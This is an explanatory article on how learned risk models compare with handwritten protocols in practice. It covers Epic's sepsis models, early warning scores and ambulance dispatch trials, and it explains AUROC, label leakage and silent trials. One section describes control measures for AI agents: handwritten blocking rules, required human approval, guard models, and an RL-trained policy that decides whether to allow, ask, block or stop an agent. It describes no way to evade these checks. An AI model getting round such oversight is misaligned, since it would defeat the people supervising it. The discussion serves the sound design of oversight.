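# When learned safety policies beat handwritten rules only on past data

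## What are rule-based protocols and learned policies, and how are they tested?

A *rule-based protocol* is a procedure written by people that specifies which action to take in response to which observations. A *learned policy* is a mapping from situations to actions that somebody has fitted to data. For example, on one hospital ward, a nurse measures a patient's pulse, breathing, blood pressure and a few other signs, adds up points from a printed chart called the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), and calls for an urgent review if the total reaches 5. On another ward, software computes a risk score from the patient's electronic record every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, determined how much a fast pulse adds to this second score by fitting the formula to 405,000 past patient encounters, rather than having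 a committee decide (Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues, 2023, *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA*).

Both wards are looking for sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis accounted for an estimated 11 million deaths in 2017, about a fifth of all deaths, according to *Prehospital qSOFA Is Associated with 30-Day Mortality Within Emergency Department Triage Strata*.

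### Three handwritten scores

The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) measures how far a patient's vital signs have moved from normal, whatever the illness. The Royal College of Physicians released it in 2012 as a common score because hospitals in Britain's National Health Service used many different ones, and staff who changed hospitals had to learn a new one. The college's *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) updates it. Six measurements earn 0 to 3 points each, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more.

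SIRS (systemic inflammatory response syndrome) is a set of four signs of inflammation that dates from a 1991 consensus conference. Two or more signs make a positive result. *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) introduced the newest of the three, qSOFA (quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), to identify patients with a suspected infection who are likely to die in hospital or need a long stay in intensive care. qSOFA has three items, and two or more make a positive result.

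Suppose a 70-year-old man comes in with a chest infection. The three scores treat the same readings like this:

| Measurement | Reading | NEWS2 points | qSOFA item met? | SIRS item met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 23 | 2 | Yes (22 or more) | Yes (above 20) |
| Oxygen saturation | 95%, without extra oxygen | 1 | – | – |
| Systolic blood pressure | 105 mmHg | 1 | No (100 or less) | – |
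| Pulse | 104 | 1 | – | Yes (above 90) |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | No (altered) | – |
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 1 | – | Yes (above 38) |
| White blood cell count | Not back yet | – | – | Unknown |
| Result | | 6: urgent review | 1 of 3: negative | At least 3 of 4: positive |

So the man is positive on two rules and negative on the third, even though all three are working as designed. SIRS responds to inflammation, which is often a healthy reaction to infection, and Singer and colleagues objected that many hospital patients who never develop an infection meet its criteria. qSOFA errs the other way and misses many patients who later turn out to be very ill. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) recommend NEWS, NEWS2, SIRS or a related score over qSOFA for hospitals that screen with a single tool. Handwritten rules therefore vary in quality,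 and a learned tool can look good or bad depending on which one its developers compare it with.

A score becomes a protocol when someone attaches actions to it. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) does this in its one-page *Suspected sepsis* flow chart. At 5 or 6 points, a competent clinician must review the patient within an hour, and staff should give antibiotics within three hours and recalculate the score hourly. If the man's breathing rate rises to 26 and his blood pressure drops to 98, his total becomes 8. He should then get antibiotics and a first dose of intravenous fluid within one hour, and a new score every 30 minutes. If he doesn't respond within an hour, a senior doctor has to come in person.

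The protocol leaves room for clinical judgement. At every score below 7, clinicians following the chart consider whether there is further cause for concern, and if they think there is, they can raise the patient's risk level above what the score gives. A score of 7 or more already puts the patient at the highest level, and no branch of the chart lowers the risk level. The Royal College of Physicians also insists that a worried clinician may always escalate, whatever the score. Researchers who compare the protocol with a learned tool by replaying old records usually compute only the score, so the comparison omits the judgement that clinicians would add on a real ward.

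### Predictions, policies and the people who act

Epic's software is a *prediction model*, which outputs a risk and leaves people to decide how to act on it. At one of the five hospitals that Schertz and colleagues studied, the system alerted staff at a score of 10 or more, although the vendor recommended a threshold between 5 and 8. Staff were not required to act on the alerts. The second ward therefore has a fitted model, a threshold that people chose, and staff who are free to ignore the alerts, and any of the three could cause a disappointing result.

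A learned policy goes further and outputs the action itself. A policy is an *intervention policy* when its action is to step in, for example to alert, treat, block, ask a human or shut something down. NICE's protocol is a handwritten intervention policy.

The usual way to fit a policy for a chain of decisions is *reinforcement learning* (RL), which means training it to collect as much reward as possible over the whole sequence. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) explain the parts using a sepsis patient, but they can also be explained using the man with the chest infection. His *state* is what his record shows at the moment of decision: vital signs, blood tests and treatments so far. The *action* is one of the doctor's options, such as giving more fluid, starting a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) or waiting.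 The *reward* is a number that people assign to results, such as +1 if he leaves hospital alive and −1 if he dies. Gottesman and colleagues warn that a badly chosen reward, such as one for hitting blood pressure targets alone, could produce a policy that overdoses vasopressors and does lasting harm.

The cycle then repeats, which makes RL different from one-time prediction. A litre of fluid given at noon changes the man's state at four o'clock and the options that remain, so a policy has to account for effects that appear much later.

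Researchers can't let an untrained policy experiment on sick people, so they use *offline RL*, which learns only from recorded decisions. The *behaviour policy* is whatever made those decisions, which in a hospital is mostly the doctors, along with any protocol they were following. Doctors may give fluids earlier to the sickest patients, who also die more often, so a careless analyst would conclude that early fluids kill. This is *confounding*, in which a common cause of treatment and outcome (here, how ill the patient was) makes a treatment look better or worse than it is.

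Records are also a much firmer check on a prediction than on a policy. If a model gave the man a high risk of sepsis, his notes show whether he developed it. But if a policy recommends a vasopressor at noon and his doctor gave fluid, the notes don't show how he would have fared on the vasopressor. Researchers have to estimate that from other patients. Estimating how a new policy would do from records of decisions made by another is called *off-policy evaluation*. Common methods rely on the patients whose doctors happened to act as the new policy would have, so the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally precise estimate, can be far smaller than the number of patients in the database.

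### Counting the alerts

In this example, a tool with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% screens 1,000 patients, 3% of whom have sepsis. That share is realistic, since Schertz and colleagues found 2.7% among 60,507 admissions.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 97 | 115 |
| No alert | 12 | 873 | 885 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with sepsis who set off an alert, 18 of 30. *Specificity* is the share of patients without sepsis who set off none, 873 of 970. A nurse on the ward notices the *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that are correct, which is 18 of 115, or just under 16%. About five alerts in six are false, even though 90% of patients without sepsis set off no alert, because those patients far outnumber the patients with sepsis.

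In a unit where 10% of patients have sepsis, the same tool would give 150 alerts, of which 60, or 40%, would be correct. A difference between the cases a model was built on and the cases it is used on is called *distribution shift*. It can also lower sensitivity and specificity, which this example held fixed.

Most papers on prediction models first report another measure, the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC summarises the ranking over every possible threshold, but ward staff have to use just one. It also doesn't account for how rare the condition is, so 16% of alerts could be correct or 40%, with the same AUROC. Schertz and colleagues left it out of their comparison because SIRS and qSOFA each have a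 single fixed threshold.

All these figures depend on knowing which 30 patients had sepsis. Singer and colleagues note that no gold-standard test exists. Epic's developers counted any encounter with a billing code for sepsis. Schertz and colleagues mainly used a surveillance definition from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which requires at least four days of antibiotics begun around the time of a blood culture, plus signs of organ dysfunction. Changing the definition changes the measured sensitivity, even when the alerts stay the same.

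### Six kinds of test

The weakest test scores a model on its own training data. The result shows little about how the model will do on new patients, because a flexible model also fits chance patterns in its training records. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, demonstrated this using records of 20,207 trauma patients and models built from four sensible predictors and ten columns of noise. The AUROC with all the data was 0.815, but models fitted to small samples scored from 0.7 to nearly 1 on their own training records.

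*Held-out data* are records from the same source that the developers kept out of training. Testing on them can reveal that kind of overestimate, but it can't show how the model performs at another hospital or in a later year. Developers often call held-out data independent, but Collins and colleagues reject that label because the data come from the same place as the training records.

*External validation* uses a site or population that supplied no training data. It can show whether accuracy carries over to that site, but not whether it will carry over to others. All three tests are usually *retrospective evaluations*, which use records that existed before the test was run.

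The next step is *silent running*, also called a silent trial or shadow mode, in which the tool runs live on patients as they arrive but nobody sees or acts on its output. This can show whether the tool copes with the real data feed, but not what staff would do with its alerts. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for spotting blocked kidneys in infants from ultrasound images. Its AUROC was 0.90 on held-out data but 0.50 in silent running, where it flagged every kidney. The patients had changed somewhat, but the main cause was a different image file format, which no retrospective test on the old files would have caught. Saving the new images as JPEG files, like the old ones, accounted for most of the AUROC's recovery to about 0.85.

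Silent running has no agreed standard yet. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 examples published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported AUROC and similar measures, and far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians on the spot found. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* found that the silent phase lasted from two weeks to ten months for models that predict deterioration in adult hospital patients.

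*Prospective evaluation* means testing a tool on new cases as they arrive, after its developers have stopped changing it. Silent running fits this definition, but here the term refers only to tests in which staff see the tool's output. These tests can show whether staff heed the alerts, override them or treat patients sooner. Without a comparison group, they can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes in the hospital over the same period.

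A *randomised trial* gives the best evidence that the tool itself changed outcomes, because chance decides which patients or wards get it. That evidence applies only to the setting and version in the trial. Because practice and software change, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, which proposes a similar sequence for heart drugs, puts continued surveillance after the trial.

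### The same choice for AI agents

Developers of AI agents, which run commands, edit files and send messages with little supervision, face a similar choice. Handwritten rules can block a command that deletes files outside a working folder, require a person's approval before a payment, or stop the agent after repeated attempts to reach a forbidden server. Alongside these rules, developers can use a *guard model*, which is trained to judge whether to allow another AI system's input, output or action. A guard model that only returns a risk score resembles Epic's model, while one whose output blocks the command is part of an intervention policy.

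RL could train a policy to make all these choices. The state would be the session so far, the actions would be to allow, ask, block or stop, and the reward would have to weigh prevented harm against interrupted work. The behaviour policy would be the existing rules and the human approvers whose decisions are recorded in the logs. What evidence should a developer or regulator require before such a policy replaces the handwritten rules? Hospitals have been trying learned tools alongside written protocols for some years, and in some cases they have measured patient outcomes.

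The phrase "failed prospectively", which people sometimes use to sum up that experience, lumps together several different cases. Some learned tools worked, while some models lost accuracy on new patients. Other models stayed accurate, but staff went on deciding as before, which is a failure of the alert or the workflow and only weak evidence against the model. Some treatment policies have never been tested on patient outcomes, so they have neither failed nor succeeded.

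## How did sepsis prediction models perform outside the data that built them?

Outside researchers have tested both versions of Epic's sepsis score, the Epic Sepsis Model. Version 1 performed much worse than its developer reported. Version 2 has largely performed as reported, although most of its alerts are still false.

### Version 1 at Michigan

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. The model is a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from a patient's record and turns the total into a score from 0 to 100. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

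Researchers at the University of Michigan checked that figure on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 of their own patients between December 2018 and October 2019, and found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%), but only 843 of those involved sepsis. Its sensitivity was therefore 33% and its positive predictive value 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

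Doctors had already given most of those 843 patients timely antibiotics. An early warning could have helped the other 183 most, but they amount to only one patient for every 38 stays the model flagged.

Epic disputed the study. As Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had left out the tuning a hospital should do before going live. Epic also counted the 183 patients in the model's favour, since staff might otherwise have missed them. A higher threshold would have cut the false alerts but missed more cases, and it could not have changed the AUROC, which covers every threshold. The study's threshold of 6 was also a reasonable choice, since it lies inside Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8 and Michigan's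 hospital operations committee had picked it for real alerts, according to Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*.

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Singh said Epic had counted every case billed as sepsis and set its onset at the time a clinician intervened. The Michigan team instead used clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Later evidence partly supports this explanation. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues,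 2026) cites a hospital study that also identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1. But it also cites an AUROC of 0.77 for version 1 in an emergency department under the clinical Sepsis-3 criteria, so the definition may not account for the whole gap.

Version 1 also did poorly at some other hospitals. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7% for sepsis within six hours at two county emergency departments in Houston, with a median warning time of zero minutes. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

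The number of alerts could also change without any change to the software. Piatek reported in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that alerts jumped across the hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, even though cancelled operations had left them with fewer patients. Kamran and colleagues cite evidence that the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC could have missed this distribution shift.

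### Predictions that came after the doctor's

Timing also inflated version 1's measured performance. Suppose the 70-year-old man with the chest infection is in hospital, and at noon his doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood cultures and an antibiotic. Version 1 uses antibiotic orders as an input, so at 12:15 his score rises and crosses the threshold. At 12:50 his blood results come back and he meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who counts every score before 12:50 will credit the model with a 35-minute warning, although the doctor acted before the score rose. This is *label leakage*, in which information about the answer gets into the inputs.

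As in this example, clinicians in 85% of Michigan's sepsis cases had already ordered a test or treatment that suggested they suspected sepsis by the time the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore evaluated version 1 at three cut-off times, on 77,582 stays, 3,766 of them with sepsis. For each stay they took the highest score before the cut-off.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
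|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a test for lactate, which doctors use to judge how severe sepsis is. When the researchers excluded predictions made after any of these orders, the model did no better than guessing. When they excluded only predictions made after one kind of order, the AUROC was 0.61 for fluids and 0.53 for blood cultures. Doctors usually order a blood culture because they already suspect a serious infection, so the order itself reveals much of what the model is supposed to predict.

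Leakage doesn't explain the whole drop, because an earlier cut-off also leaves the model less information. The typical sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of suspicion, and 79 by the time they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders and used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. Much of the drop for Epic's model therefore probably came from the harder task, and the rest from its dependence on what clinicians had already done.

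This is a demanding test, since the model must flag sepsis earlier than doctors do in patients whom the doctors recognised anyway. A model could fail it and still help the few patients whom staff overlook, who are hard to identify from old records. Epic responded in Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* that hospitals using the model had reported fewer sepsis deaths and faster antibiotic treatment. That claim about outcomes needs its own evidence and doesn't rebut the finding about early predictions.

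### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a rebuilt model in 2022. It replaced the old definition of sepsis with the international consensus definition, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The new model uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can also tune it on their own past patients.

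In the largest test so far, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (February 2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues studied 227,091 encounters, including emergency visits, at four US health systems just after each had switched to version 2 of the model. To compare the sites, they found the score threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

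| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value per prediction, next 4 hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Version 2 mostly matched or exceeded the AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 from Epic's own tests. Michigan came in just below that range, Oregon inside it, and the other two above it. Version 1, which ran silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, version 2's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. However, all four health systems had tuned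 the model beforehand, so the study can't show how well it works without tuning.

The thresholds differ so much that one hospital can't safely use another's. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases at Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had many more alerts at Michigan's threshold of 14. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC of the four but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was rarer there (1.8% of the encounters analysed, against 6.4%).

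Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour when a complete blood count isn't back yet, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no count. These exclusions, shown in the last row of the table, removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The tool had no usable score for these patients before they became septic, and counting them as missed would lower its sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

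The live setting introduced another possible bias. Staff saw version 2's alerts, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the Sepsis-3 definition that the researchers used. An alert could therefore help a patient meet the definition and then be counted as a correct prediction. Version 1 ran silently, so its alerts could not affect treatment in this way. Sepsis rates at the four systems stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests that the effect was small.

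According to Wong and colleagues, Epic counted more than 100 health care organisations still using version 1 in August 2025, and 95 using version 2.

### Scoring patients or scoring predictions

The table's two rows of positive predictive values come from the same model and thresholds, but one ranges from 13% to 26% and the other from 2% to 4% because they define a correct alert differently. Suppose a patient develops sepsis on her third day in hospital, and her score crosses the threshold nine times on the first day and once in the four hours before onset. Scoring per encounter counts her as one success, while scoring per prediction with a four-hour horizon counts one correct alert and nine false ones.

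The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 per patient and per prediction on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The model ran silently and without local tuning. Its AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. Its positive predictive value was 14.5% per patient and about 4% per prediction, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

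For the per-patient figure, the researchers used each patient's highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never developed it, from the whole stay. This method excludes any earlier false alerts for patients who later developed sepsis. Short stays also raise the figure, because the typical patient without sepsis left after 4.7 hours and had little time to trigger a false alert. For the per-prediction figure, they checked at each hour of the stay whether high scores were followed by sepsis within eight hours, then averaged the hourly AUROCs.

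That averaging makes 0.62 hard to compare with the per-prediction AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 that Wong and colleagues found over four hours. If researchers pool predictions from every stage of a stay, a model can raise its AUROC by giving higher scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis begins. An hour-by-hour AUROC compares only patients who have been in hospital equally long. The Boston model was also untuned, so part of the gap may not be due to the method.

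The right unit depends on what staff do with an alert. The per-encounter figure is a fair guide if an alert puts the patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, but the per-prediction figure is closer to a nurse's experience if each alert sends the nurse to the bedside to check for imminent sepsis. At the four health systems, staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find one case that began within four hours.

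Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce the alert burden, and Wong and colleagues recommend it. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert, the AUROC dropped to 0.53. They suggest that when a patient later develops sepsis, an early false alert can silence the useful one. A hospital that adds muting after validating the model is therefore using an untested system.

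### Three definitions, three results

Dutta and colleagues compared the same patients' scores against three definitions of sepsis. They ran a locally trained version 2 silently at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system and analyzed 198,494 encounters. The SEP-1 definition, which Medicare uses for quality reporting, gave 2,366 sepsis cases and an AUROC of 0.94. Sepsis-3, which the hospitals had used to train the model, gave 5,832 cases and an AUROC of 0.89. The surveillance definition that requires several days of antibiotics gave 3,881 cases and an AUROC of 0.85.

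The ranking changes again if staff care most about false alerts. At thresholds that balanced sensitivity against specificity, 11.4% of flagged encounters involved sepsis under Sepsis-3 and 6.8% under SEP-1, even though SEP-1 had the higher AUROC. The percentage was higher under Sepsis-3 because it counts more patients as having sepsis.

The researchers also repeated the test for label leakage and found no significant loss of accuracy before treatment. This supports version 2, but part of the test was easy to pass because of how the study defined Sepsis-3 onset. Onset was the time of the first qualifying culture or antibiotic, so the ordinary analysis already excluded nearly everything that followed those orders. The lactate test was a more independent check. Before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, still far above version 1's 0.47.

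### Learned scores against handwritten ones

The Michigan studies of version 1 and the three 2026 studies of version 2 compare Epic's model with its developer's figures, with an older version or with the timing of doctors' orders. None of them tests a handwritten rule on the same patients. Wong and colleagues write that version 2 outperforms two such rules, SIRS and qSOFA, but they base this on results from other hospitals.

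Early direct comparisons favoured learned models. In *Sepsis Prediction and Vital Signs Ranking in Intensive Care Unit Patients* (2018), a combination of learned models predicted sepsis with an AUROC of 0.90, while three handwritten scores had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.54. Some of that margin reflects how weak the handwritten scores were, since an AUROC of 0.44 is worse than guessing. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019) found that version 1 of the Epic model was moderately accurate at five hospitals, and more accurate than the early warning score system they were using.

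Schertz and colleagues compared version 1, which they call the Sepsis Prediction Model, in more detail with SIRS, qSOFA and SOFA (the longer organ-failure score behind qSOFA). They also checked how often each tool had turned positive by 15 minutes before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or blood cultures.

| Tool and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sepsis cases positive before clinicians acted |
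|---|---|---|---|
| Epic version 1, 8 or more | 85% | 73% | 19.7% |
| Epic version 1, 5 or more | 95% | 53% | – |
| SIRS, 2 or more | 95% | 42% | 43.3% |
| qSOFA, 2 or more | 83% | 69% | 24.8% |
| SOFA, rise of 2 or more | 97% | 43% | 37.3% |

Epic's learned model classified patients better than the handwritten rules. At a threshold of 5, it matched the sensitivity of SIRS with fewer false positives, and at 8 it had higher sensitivity and fewer false positives than qSOFA. But it was less timely than SIRS, which was positive before doctors acted in more than twice as many sepsis cases as Epic's model at 8. Schertz and colleagues concluded that poor timeliness limits the model's clinical use.

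The timing comparison may have favored SIRS, though. SIRS was positive in 58% of admissions without sepsis, and a rule that fires for most patients will often fire early. Four of the five hospitals also had live SIRS alerts in their emergency departments. If a doctor ordered a blood culture because of a SIRS alert, SIRS would count as having come first, and Epic's model could benefit in a similar way at only one hospital. Even so, the comparison gives no reason to think that version 1 would have warned doctors sooner than SIRS.

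The other large comparison covers deterioration in general. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) tested six scores on 362,926 hospital stays at seven campuses of the Yale New Haven Health System. The scores were judged on how well they predicted transfer from a ward to intensive care, or death on a ward, within 24 hours. One of them was the Epic Deterioration Index, a separate product from Epic's sepsis model. The table gives the results for four of the scores, with thresholds set to catch about as many deteriorations as a NEWS of 5.

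| Score | Type | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | Learned | 0.895 | 17.3% |
| NEWS | Handwritten | 0.829 | 9.5% |
| Rothman Index | Learned | 0.828 | 6.9% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Learned | 0.808 | 6.3% |

NEWS, a handwritten rule, beat Epic's learned index at all seven campuses. At a higher threshold, where few patients trigger an alert, NEWS gave a median warning of eight hours and Epic's index gave one hour. But eCART, another learned tool, beat NEWS at every campus. Counted by hospital stay, eCART flagged 73,761 patients where NEWS flagged 115,301, and it caught only 66 fewer of the roughly 14,000 deteriorations that NEWS found. AgileMD, which sells eCART, is listed among the authors' affiliations, which is a reason to want an independent repeat of eCART's win. The affiliation matters less for the comparison of NEWS with Epic's index. Because one learned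 tool beat NEWS and the other lost to it, a hospital has to test the particular product it means to buy.

Even then, a higher AUROC may not make a better alert system. NewYork-Presbyterian, a hospital group that triggers its sepsis alerts with SIRS, was considering Epic's score as a replacement. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) modeled the choice using records of 85,160 encounters from eight of the group's hospitals. It found that an algorithm with a higher AUROC can make the whole system less effective when staff time is limited, because a team that can assess only a few patients in a shift doesn't benefit from a better ranking of the patients it won't reach.

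## What happened when learned triage was tried in ambulance dispatch centres?

Two randomised trials in ambulance dispatch centres measured a learned model's accuracy separately from its effect on dispatchers. In Copenhagen, the model was as accurate on live calls as on past ones, but dispatchers who saw its alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests. In Sweden, dispatchers usually followed the tool, and their choices showed a modest improvement that was barely statistically significant.

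### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops outside hospital, the dispatcher answering the emergency call has to recognise the arrest from what the caller says, send help and talk the caller through chest compressions. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues tested software that analyses the words of each call and updates the probability of a cardiac arrest every second (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, 2021). If the probability passes a fixed threshold, the software shows an alert on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers can ignore the alert, but if they accept it, they are supposed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately.

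The software processed 169,049 live calls over 16 months, including 1,110 about cardiac arrests. Its accuracy was nearly the same as in an earlier test on past calls.

| | Model, past calls | Model, live calls | Dispatchers, live calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84.1% | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.3% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | – | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The model therefore found more of the arrests than the dispatchers did, but it also raised many more false alarms. In the live test, the servers were too small for the load, and the software was down for a quarter of all calls. Replaying old calls could not have revealed this problem.

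To find out whether the alerts helped, the researchers randomised the calls that the model flagged. Dispatchers saw the alerts in one group, while the software recorded but hid them in the other. The researchers excluded false alerts and some other calls, such as those where someone had started resuscitation before phoning, which left 654 confirmed arrests. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they didn't. The P value was .15, so a difference at least this large would occur about 15% of the time if the alerts had no effect.

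The alerts didn't speed up recognition either. It took about 1.7 minutes in both groups. Dispatchers recognised an arrest about 20 seconds after an alert appeared, and about 22 seconds after a hidden alert would have appeared. They gave instructions for chest compressions in 65% of the calls with a visible alert and 62% of the others, not a significant difference.

The trial had little room to show a benefit, however. The dispatchers' overall sensitivity of 77.5% includes arrests that the model missed, but only calls that the model flagged could enter the trial. Dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of the arrests in flagged calls without help, so even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 9.5 percentage points, less than the 10-point difference the researchers had planned the trial to detect. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the trial's counts runs from a loss of about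 2 points to a gain of about 7, so the result is compatible with both useless and moderately useful alerts.

If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised another 54 arrests, 22 in the group with visible alerts and 32 in the other. They would also have acted on 4,283 false alerts, which made up more than four-fifths of all alerts. Dispatchers had already sent a full cardiac arrest response to most of those calls. Responding to the remaining 1,519 would have increased the number of ambulances sent by 2.7%, or about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised. The trial measured recognition, not survival, so it can't show how many lives this would have saved.

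Blomberg and colleagues attribute the result to dispatchers not complying with the alerts, and write that they should have trained the dispatchers better. They also want fewer false alerts. False alerts probably contributed to the noncompliance, because a dispatcher who has seen four false alerts for every correct one has some reason to trust the caller's account over the alert. Dispatchers may also have learned from the alerts they saw and become better at handling calls where the alert was hidden, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

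### Choosing between waiting patients in Sweden

The Swedish tool addresses a different decision. When two or more patients are waiting and one ambulance becomes free, the dispatcher has to choose who gets it. Nurses at the dispatch centre in Uppsala already use a rule-based system, which takes them through a set of questions for each complaint and recommends a priority.

Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues trained models on ambulance patients from 2016 and 2017 and tested them on 13,595 patients from 2018 (*A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting*, 2019). They call the 2018 dataset prospective, but they ran the models on the records after the fact, so the evaluation was retrospective. One learned score used only what was known at dispatch, and another added what the ambulance crew recorded. The table gives the AUROC of each learned score, of NEWS and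 of the priorities that nurses had assigned.

| Outcome | Nurses' priority | NEWS | Learned score, dispatch data | Learned score, ambulance data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission to hospital | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Intensive care or death in hospital | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Death within two days | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The dispatch score beat the nurses' priorities on all three outcomes, but NEWS beat the dispatch score on the two most serious ones. A dispatcher can't use NEWS during a call because someone has to measure the patient's vital signs first. When the learned score also used the ambulance data, it beat NEWS on all three outcomes.

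The comparison was somewhat unfair to the nurses, because they judge who needs an ambulance quickly, and those patients don't always need a hospital bed. A patient with a severe allergic reaction needs help at once but may need little hospital care after treatment at the scene. When the researchers used the learned score to reassign the 2018 priorities, the new order was better at separating patients by hospital outcome, but in most cases worse at separating them by whether they had needed treatment from the ambulance crew. Spangler and colleagues concluded that only a trial, preferably a randomised one, could show whether the score would improve decisions.

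Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) ran a trial called MADLAD at the dispatch centres in Uppsala and neighbouring Västmanland. Their paper, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, reports on 1,245 situations with too few ambulances, involving 2,764 adults. All the patients were low priority, meaning they needed an ambulance but not lights and sirens.

Suppose a woman with a fever and a man with back pain are both waiting when an ambulance becomes free. The dispatcher selects both names, and the software randomly assigns the pair to the intervention or control group. In the intervention group, the screen marks the patient with the higher risk score and shows whether the model's confidence is high or low. In the control group, the software stores the scores without showing them. In both groups, the dispatcher then talks to the nurses who took the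 calls and decides whom to help first.

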